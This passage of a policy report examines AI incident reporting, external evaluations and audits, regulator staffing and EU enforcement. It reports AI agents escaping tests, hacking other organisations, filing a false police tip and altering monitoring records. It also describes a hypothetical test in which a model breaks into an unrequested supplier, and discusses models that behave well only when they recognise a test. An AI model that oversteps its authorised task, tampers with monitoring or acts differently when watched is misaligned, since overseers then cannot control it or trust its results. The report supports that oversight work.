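In a GovAI brief published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara argues that existing rules don't reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that the industry learns from them. The table pairs each of the brief's recommendations with an incident where it would probably have made a difference.

| Recommendation | Incident | Likely change |
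|---|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | RubyGems | OpenAI would have had to report an attempted exploitation even if it failed |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Anthropic's three breaches | The reporting duty would apply even to a model that was never on the market |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Hugging Face | OpenAI could not have refused an outside investigation or limited its scope |
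| Require more reliable attribution of agents to their developers | Hugging Face | The victim might have identified OpenAI's agents before 20 July |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | RubyGems | Fuller records might have settled whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw |
| Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly | The German-language website | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting a minor case |
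| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | RubyGems, then Hugging Face | Repairs after the May incident might have prevented or limited the July attack |

The first two recommendations work best together. A near-miss rule that exempted testing would not have covered most of these events, and a rule that covered testing but required serious harm would not have covered the RubyGems incident or the visa applications. The last row is the most speculative because the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents may have had different causes.

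None of the seven directly requires a developer to look for incidents, so they might not have shortened the two months before Anthropic found the false police tip. A marker identifying the tip as the work of an Anthropic agent could have helped, because the police could then have called the company in July.

### Objections to mandatory near-miss reports and outside investigations

Deciding whether to report a near miss requires judging what harm could have happened. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents did at RubyGems, so a regulator that wanted to punish the failure to report would have to prove both what happened and what harm it might have caused. Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring reports of specific observable events, such as an agent reaching a system outside its authorised test.

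Mandatory reports can also make careful companies look worse. Suppose one developer searches a year of test records and finds twelve escapes, while another doesn't search and so reports none. If officials or customers compare the totals, the first company has a reason to search less next year. Fear of lawsuits adds to this incentive, now that California has sued OpenAI. Safe harbors address both problems, but overly broad ones may make it harder for victims to get compensation.

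Outside investigators would need access to unreleased models, details of unfixed security flaws and sometimes the victim's data, and a leak could cause another attack. An investigation could also delay repairs if the developer had to leave systems untouched to preserve evidence. OpenAI already has to answer the Commission and a state lawsuit, and Virkkunen said several US states were also investigating. Another inquiry might repeat the same questions. Staff are also likely to say less if courts can use their answers.

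These are good reasons to limit mandatory investigations to grave cases and protect what investigators see, but they don't justify letting the developer decide whether there is an investigation. The voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons, according to GovAI, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A company also has less reason to invite investigators when nobody outside knows about an attack than when the victim has made it public. A workable rule would require an investigation whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without authorisation. This would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and the three companies that Anthropic's models hacked, but not the visa applications, for which the developer's own report would probably be enough.

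## Independent evaluation and audits

Outsiders can check a developer before any incident occurs, either by testing its models before release or by auditing each year whether it does what it promised. Illinois is the only American state that requires either check, and its audits begin in 2028. In the EU, developers that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to outside tests, with two exceptions. The Commission has also been able to run its own tests since August 2026. Elsewhere, outside checks generally need the developer's consent, except for China's content review.

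### What each kind of check can establish

In an external evaluation, someone other than the developer tests what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators who get the water-plant model to write working attack code have proved that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed. Evaluators also learn little about whether the company follows its safety framework.

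A compliance audit compares a company's records and conduct with what the law or the company's own framework requires. An auditor with access to the test records could report a release that broke a precise commitment, but would have to accept the same release if the commitment were vague. A clean audit therefore means that the company kept its commitments, which may have required little.

State evaluations use much the same tests as private ones, and neither can prove that a danger is absent. Officials may know more about attackers, for example from secret intelligence, and a few authorities can demand access that private evaluators have to negotiate.

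Compliance audits are easy to confuse with model evaluations. The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance but doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model, yet CSIS lists Illinois among the states with mandatory "third-party model evaluations".

### How an evaluation before release runs

Practice varies, but an external evaluation of the water-plant model would go roughly like this:

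1. The developer and the evaluator agree on which risks to test, how long the evaluator has, what security rules apply and what the evaluator may publish.
2. The developer gives access, ideally to two versions of the model: the one it plans to release and one with as few safeguards as possible.
3. The evaluator runs the tests. It might put the model in a simulated waterworks network and count how often it reaches the pumps, while specialists try to talk the release version out of its refusals.
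4. The evaluator writes a report. The developer usually checks a draft for trade secrets and factual errors, and may dispute the conclusions.
5. The developer replies by repairing the safeguards and asking for a new test, by limiting who can use the model, or by releasing it anyway.

What an evaluator can learn depends largely on its access to the model. Through the ordinary customer interface, it sees only questions and answers, so it can't tell whether the model refused because it lacks the skill or because a filter blocked the request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access under the EU Code can include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

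The timing of an evaluation matters nearly as much. If an evaluator finds a way around the safeguards three weeks before launch, the developer has time to fix the problem and test again. If this happens on the last day, the developer has to choose between delaying the release and going ahead with a known flaw, and in most countries it makes that choice alone.

### Illinois's annual audit

In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the audit.

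The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It must then report:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve;
- how well the company's internal controls work, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- who took part, what they examined, and how they handled conflicts of interest.

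Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some. But the act doesn't clearly entitle officials to an unredacted report, which is a strange gap in a law meant to provide verification.

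The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, risks from internal use and false statements. It doesn't directly cover the separate duty to report incidents, but an auditor could still notice a badly run incident process because the framework has to describe that process. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours, not the 15 days given in CSIS's comparison.

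The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators had already amended it to address several concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should contain and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

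### How California and New York dropped the duty

The other two states nearly adopted the same requirement. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a mandatory outside check, but CSIS reports that it met fierce opposition, and the signed text left it out. California's SB 53 originally had no such duty. Legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

Both states still require companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved in their evaluations, and a company may lawfully answer "not at all." Customers and journalists can hold that answer against the company, but neither state can order it to hire an outside evaluator. Massachusetts's pending bill would work the same way, while Michigan's would make outside evaluation mandatory. CSIS thinks Michigan's requirement could still be dropped, as California's was.

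Illinois may have succeeded in requiring audits because it legislated last. Developers already had to write frameworks for California and New York, so the audit added only one new burden. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set in which Illinois supplies "the audit layer". A developer that operates in all three states will probably use a single framework, so the Illinois audit could in effect check its promises to California and New York too.

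In June 2026 US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft under which CAISI, the federal evaluation institute, would license private organisations to audit large developers. The GW center considers this stricter than the EU's rules, which let manufacturers declare their own products compliant. That comparison is accurate for many ordinary AI products but not for frontier models, whose developers are subject to Article 55 and, if they have signed it, the Code.

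### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who do the checking, without requiring any developer to undergo a check.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for earning the designation and the procedure for losing it, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, and the act has an express provision that no developer has to hire a verifier.

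A developer has one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its model, a court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the act, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

In July, a California Assembly committee analysis described a version of the bill that would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The enacted version has no commission. Instead, applicants propose their own metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. Two verifiers could therefore test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, at least until the working groups the act creates agree on common standards.

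From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The legislature softened this bill too. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on it. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply once the audit ends, unless the act's general rule against compromising interests prevents it.

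Governor Newsom's November proposals would require developers to be assessed by these verifiers. Without such a law, California will have a register of verifiers and a quality mark for their services, but no frontier developer in the state will have to hire one.

### External evaluation under the EU Code

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but lets them do it internally. The Code goes further by requiring its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess each model, unless one of two exceptions applies.

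A signatory can skip the outside test if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. This makes sense for a minor update, since evaluators are scarce and would learn little from testing nearly the same model twice. But the developer makes the comparison, and it could miss a large improvement in the updated model's hacking ability that an outside test might catch.

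The other exception applies if the developer can't secure a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer that starts looking a week before launch, or offers evaluators only the customer interface and no right to publish, may well find nobody. The Commission would have to ask when the search began and what terms the developer offered, because otherwise almost any developer could use the exception.

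Industry representatives objected that the whole requirement went beyond the Act. CSIS confirms that the Act's text doesn't mandate outside evaluation, but signing the Code is optional.

### The Commission's own power to evaluate

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, even without the developer's consent. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists two purposes for such tests: assessing compliance when the information the office has requested is insufficient, and investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of member states. Developers that refuse access can be fined.

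*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission unusually deep access to a developer's model. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules took effect eight days later. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the testers ask and train the model to answer them.

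The Commission may appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is much stricter than Illinois's rule, and it creates a practical problem because most people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. But the Commission only has to consider such contracts, so it can still appoint an experienced evaluator whose past work looks harmless.

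The same regulation contains the EU's closest equivalent to a power to block a release. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and an apparent breach of the Act. A bad test result would not be enough by itself, but a developer that went ahead with a release despite an obvious, unmitigated systemic risk would probably breach Article 55.

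By late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Unsatisfactory answers would give it grounds for its first evaluation, though the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models could complicate that evaluation.

### The evaluation institutes

Most governments that test frontier models do so through an institute without regulatory powers. The United Kingdom and the United States founded theirs in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May and South Korea in November of that year. These institutes belong to an international network that the UK institute now coordinates. The network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025.

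| Body | Where it sits | Access to models | Power to act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | By agreement | None |
| CAISI (United States) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | By agreement with five developers | None of its own |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | By agreement | None |
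| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | By agreement | None of its own; the science ministry can order corrections |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | By agreement | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of existing research bodies | By agreement | None; the internet regulator can refuse a filing |
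| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Binghamton University | Probably by agreement | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can compel it under Article 92 | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The AI Office belongs to the same network as the institutes but is also a regulator, so it can issue orders based on test results. In China, by contrast, the association that appeared in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes mainly brings existing laboratories together and represents them abroad. The provincial officials who question a chatbot before launch have the legal power, but they focus on content.

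CAISI's agreements let it assess models' capabilities and national security implications before release. When the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, CAISI also took on the role of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That role may make it awkward for CAISI to publish unfavorable findings about American companies' models. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

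New York's centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT, the state's AI office, review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The RAISE Act requires developers to publish frameworks but not to hand over models, so the centre will probably have to ask developers for access. Its reviews could still matter, because DIGIT can write rules and the centre could show it which promises are too vague to check.

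Voluntary testing has proved unreliable before. In April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had not shared their most advanced models for testing before release. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said companies were waiting for the British and American AI safety institutes to agree on common procedures. Companies have since signed more testing agreements, but they can still decline new ones.

#### What a state test could find

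As an invented example of what state testing can produce, suppose the UK institute tests the water-plant model in a simulation before release, with the filters that catch dangerous requests switched off. The institute asks the model to find security holes in one company's network and counts how often the model also breaks into a supplier that nobody asked it to attack.

The new model does so in 30% of runs, and the developer's previous model in 6%.

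The comparison is more informative than either figure alone because it suggests that the newer model oversteps its task much more often. The number of runs also matters. If runs are independent, an evaluator who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing the newer model do this at least once, but only about a 46% chance with the older one, so a short test could easily miss this behaviour in the older model.

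The figures wouldn't measure how often customers would encounter the problem, since customers would use the model with its filters on. The institute also couldn't stop the release, because it tests by agreement and can't give the developer orders.

### Whether companies can grade themselves

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Rishi Sunak used nearly the same phrase as British prime minister in 2023. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model loses money with every week of delay, and the staff who choose the tests work for the people who want to launch. Even honest staff can skew the findings if they stop looking for problems once the results are good enough. Outside evaluation also makes results easier to compare, because one evaluator can give several companies' models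 the same test.

Hardly anyone defends pure self-grading. The serious objections are about whether outsiders can do better.

Few people are qualified to do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. A legal duty also creates demand for audits, which gives auditing firms a reason to train people before the deadline. The staffing needed for audits seems manageable. If a dozen developers each needed five specialists for three months a year, fifteen full-time auditors would be enough. Testing every new model in depth would take many more, so the shortage justifies the Code's exceptions better than it justifies opposing Illinois's audits.

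The companies also pay their auditors. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have an incentive to please a client who can hire someone else next year. This incentive is unusually strong because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with five clients who pay equal fees loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. Illinois could reduce the problem by having the state assign auditors and bill the developers for them. The Commission already chooses its own experts under Article 92.

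Audits could leak secrets, and the theft of model weights would be worse than the leak of an embarrassing trade secret. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the premises. These precautions are reasonable for weights and attack methods, but applying them to every document would make it hard for an auditor to prove a finding that the company disputes.

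The hardest objection to independent evaluation is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever a task looks artificial, the results may not show how it behaves in real use. More realistic tests help, as does the deep access in the Code, because a model's written reasoning or internal activity may reveal that it has noticed the test. Neither is dependable, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. Developers' own tests have the same problem, so it is not a reason to leave evaluation to them. It makes records of real use more valuable, and a compliance auditor or the Commission can ask for those even when the model has passed every test.

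## The technical training and expertise of officials

A regulator gains little from the right to demand test results if its staff can't tell a good test from a bad one. As of late 2026, the United Kingdom has over 100 technical specialists working on frontier models but no frontier AI law. The EU has such a law and about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The American state offices that receive companies' reports appear not to have published any staff figures.

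### What "training officials" can mean

General AI courses teach civil servants what the technology does and how to use it at work. The US AI Training Act of 2022 requires the White House budget office to provide such a course for federal staff who buy or manage technology. The course covers how AI works, its benefits and its risks, and the office must update it at least every two years. The General Services Administration counted more than 4,800 participants in its 2023 training series. This kind of training can help officials avoid buying poor AI products, but it doesn't prepare them to test frontier models.

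Specialist training teaches inspectors and lawyers to apply a particular law, including how to request documents, preserve evidence and respect a company's right to be heard. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but prescribes no course. The AI Office mostly recruits lawyers who already have relevant experience. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a legal officer with a master's degree needs at least two years' work in fields such as EU digital, competition or product safety law.

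Governments can also hire researchers who have already built or tested models. A short course for existing officials can't replace hiring them, because the skills take years of practice.

No regulator compared here appears to have published all of the length, graduate numbers and results of a course for supervisors of frontier models. Attendance figures don't show whether officials judge evidence better after training. A government could check this cheaply by giving trained and untrained officials the same flawed test report and counting the flaws each group finds.

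### Checking a claim about weapons

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives an amateur no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It cites a trial in which 40 people without laboratory training attempted a harmless stand-in task. Six of the 20 people with access to the model succeeded, compared with four of the 20 without access. The developer concludes that there was "no statistically significant difference".

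| What officials must find out | Skills needed |
|---|---|
| Which weapons and users the claim covers, and what other help the developer compared the model with | Biology and threat analysis, sometimes with access to secret intelligence |
| Whether the developer tested the model without filters and with the tools an attacker would have | Machine-learning engineering |
| Whether the stand-in task includes the steps that usually defeat amateurs | Laboratory experience and test design |
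| Whether the trial was large enough to detect a dangerous effect | Statistics |
| Whether a new test gives the same answer | Model testing and secure computing |
| Whether the remaining risk breaches the law | Law, with technical advice |

Someone who had taken only a general course might read "no significant difference" as "no difference". A statistician would calculate the range of effects compatible with the data. The usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval from –17 to +37 percentage points, so the model might make no difference or might help a great deal. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points. That result would suggest that the model helps, which would count against the developer.

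The developer's report might also omit that the model's filters were on and blocked half the participants' questions. An engineer who has run such tests would ask about this at once and could repeat part of the trial on an unfiltered version. Hiring researchers matters more for frontier models than for most other products because four of the six questions in the table are about experiments on the model.

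Regulators still need lawyers, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw but ignores the company's procedural rights may lose the case in court. The AI Office therefore plans case teams that mix technical specialists, lawyers and operations staff. Its July 2026 call for applicants lists expertise in model evaluation, the theft of model weights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For technical candidates, knowledge of EU policy is an advantage but not a requirement.

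### Staff at the EU AI Office

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. It was due to start work in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and intended to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160. It had around 145 when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

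Only some of the AI Office's staff work on frontier models. Before the office's enforcement powers began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 on 28 July. The difference may come from vacancies or from different ways of counting the team. If all 36 were technical specialists and split evenly among the four risks that the Code of Practice always covers, nine people would monitor each risk across all developers.

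AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may largely be the existing team, since Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites a late-September New York Times article that still put the safety unit at about 40 people.

The Commission expects to fill about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Two units will share these posts, which include lawyers and paralegals, so the number of people who can test models will rise by fewer than 40. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, Dagens PS reports. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units together. Neither figure comes with a published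 workload calculation, so they are better evidence that the Commission is short of staff than of how many more people it needs.

The office also has too few staff to examine every risk in depth at once, so it has to choose between them. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it not to devote all its enforcement resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. Her concern is reasonable, since the Act also covers manipulation and fundamental rights.

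### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruiting technical staff. Transformer found AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The UK's AI Security Institute can't match the companies either, but it supplements normal civil service pay. Its advertisement for one senior grade offers a base salary of £55,805 plus a "technical talent allowance" of £49,195 to £59,195, which roughly doubles the base salary. Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range is about $195,000 at the exchange rate of late 2025.

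Nationality rules further limit whom regulators can hire. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens who have a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language and pass a selection test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had accepted other jobs while waiting months for a decision. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A newly arrived biologist might therefore be able to test a model long before being cleared to see secret intelligence about who would misuse it.

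The contracts in the Commission's 2026 call last one year at first and six years at most. Someone who joins in 2027 and learns how each developer runs its tests must therefore leave that post by 2033, and may go to work for one of those developers.

### The regulators compared

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. Its parent department, DSIT, said in its 2025–26 report that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The table's figures are not strictly comparable, because some count all staff and others only specialists. "None known" means the body does not appear to have published a figure.

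| Body | Staff | Money | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, including some 35–40 on AI safety | €46.5 million initially | Dagens PS, August 2026; Uuk, October 2026; Transformer, 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical; about 250 in all in August 2025 | £66 million a year | DSIT, 2025–26; Transformer, 2025; AI Security Institute, undated |
| CAISI (United States) | None known | $10 million initially | Budget allocation, March 2024 |
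| California Office of Emergency Services | None known for AI | None known for AI | – |
| New York's DIGIT | None known | Charges on large developers | RAISE Act, 2026 |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | At least 30 planned | 10–20 billion won a year planned | Government plans, 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 23 | None known | Early count, undated |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | None known for AI | None known for AI | – |

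The British institute has an easier job in one respect, because its researchers don't have to build legal cases or supervise compliance. Uuk made this point when he compared the two bodies, but still found it hard to understand why the EU was so much less ambitious.

CAISI may soon lose some of its expertise. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three CAISI officials to the White House. The move could improve advice to the president, but it would leave CAISI with fewer people to run tests.

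California's gap in expertise matters most for incident reports, because companies can keep them very short. An official who receives a report that an agent "altered its monitoring records" has to know what to ask next, but the Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It has begun to bring in specialists. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, joined the office from the University of Oxford, according to the author notes published by Ziosi and colleagues.

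New York's funding for DIGIT could be more durable than an ordinary budget because the office can charge large developers for its costs. It would have more sources of income if the number of large developers grew. But DIGIT must still persuade specialists to take state jobs, and outsiders cannot judge whether it has succeeded until it publishes staff numbers.

### Borrowed expertise

Regulators that can't hire enough specialists can seek advice from outside experts. The EU has gone furthest in this. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms. They have backgrounds in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of technology on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to test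 them, and it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

The panel was appointed too late for the first job the Commission had planned for it. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the enforcement powers began, but the panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

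Panel members have since contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is a good use of outside experts, because a well-chosen question makes an evasive answer easier to spot. At the meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still defining its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

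The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, who supports its work on model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced his appointment on 3 August, about 20 months after applications for the post closed in December 2024.

Regulators also have narrower sources of expertise. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission can also hire outside experts for a single evaluation. New York has its centre at Binghamton University. The UK institute can also take people on secondment, borrowing them from their usual employers for a fixed period.

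Temporary experts bring skills that a regulator couldn't afford permanently, and a regulator may need a specialist in virus engineering for only three weeks a year. But these experts usually take their knowledge with them when they leave. Permanent staff also have to define the assignment, recognise a poor answer and turn the findings into a decision that survives a legal challenge. A regulator without experts of its own would struggle even to choose the right contractor.

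### Movement between companies and regulators

The people best qualified to judge frontier developers have often worked for them. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Leung also advises the British prime minister on AI. Simon Möller joined the EU's safety unit from Google. Regulators also compete with each other for staff. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the AI Office, and at least two AI Office employees moved to the UK institute in 2025.

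An official who used to work for an AI company knows where its tests are weak and which questions its staff would rather avoid, but may also own shares in it, sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return. Research on other regulators supports both points.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend accused companies had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill, although the evidence was less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite pattern among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and those patents tended to be of lower quality.

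AI evaluators probably resemble the patent examiners more than the lawyers. A defence firm may value a lawyer with a tough record because it sells courtroom skill to many clients, whereas an evaluator's best-paid next job may be at one of the few companies whose models they have tested. This supports a waiting period before evaluators can join such a company, with compensation so the rule doesn't deter applicants. A ban on hiring from industry would be harder to justify because it would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests.

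Officials can also suspend outside roles. In 2026, the Commission appointed the Danish executive Jim Hagemann Snabe as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. According to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission ernennt erstmals KI-Sonderbeauftragten*, the Commission checked him for conflicts of interest, and he agreed to give up his seat on a Google Cloud advisory board during his mandate. The envoy has no part in enforcement. For an official who judges safety tests, shares and promised jobs would matter at least as much as board seats.

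### When officials depend on the developer

A regulator with too few experts has to rely on the developer's account of its own model. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. SB 53 relies even more on developers' expertise, because California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to run its own tests.

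Aviation shows how a regulator's dependence on companies for technical expertise can fail, even when the regulator is experienced. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in 2019 that the US regulator did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently Boeing's proposals for certifying it. Boeing's information about the function was fragmented, and the regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

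Hiring experts is not enough if the decisive information never reaches them, even at an agency like the US aviation regulator, which had far more staff and decades more experience than any AI office. AI regulators need the power to obtain that information. They also need some staff to look for what a company's report leaves out, since a team that only checks it against a list would approve a complete report on the wrong test.

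Officials who can't follow the technical evidence may also be too strict. If they are told that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards, they may be unable to tell whether the bypass produces textbook chemistry or a working attack plan, and so may withdraw the model in either case. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone in government had first reproduced the reported flaw.

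Governments can limit the risks of hiring officials from industry with disclosure, waiting periods and a second reviewer who has no tie to the company. These precautions can't make up for a lack of understanding. If nobody in the office can find the flaw in a trial of 40 people, a second reviewer with the same training will miss it.

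## Who enforces the rules and with what penalties

Enforcement powers differ by jurisdiction. In the European Union, one office can handle a case from the first inquiry through to the fine. In California and New York, one office collects documents and the attorney general sues. China's internet regulator can stop a service without going to court, while Japan's government can only investigate and advise.

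### One office in Brussels

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the safeguards on the water-plant model block far fewer than 95% of dangerous requests. The case could go through these steps:

1. The office talks to the developer informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice.
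2. It sends a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the office tests the model itself.
4. The Commission asks for measures, which can go as far as withdrawing the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
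5. If it is considering a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
6. The Commission imposes the fine. The developer can challenge it before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches no such condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though these measures are harsher. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate.

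*Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the European Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, mishandled an information request, failed to carry out a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information or access, but the current text applies 3% to all four violations.

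Other parts of the Act carry higher maximum fines than a developer could face for releasing a model that helps criminals attack waterworks. A company that uses a prohibited practice such as social scoring risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

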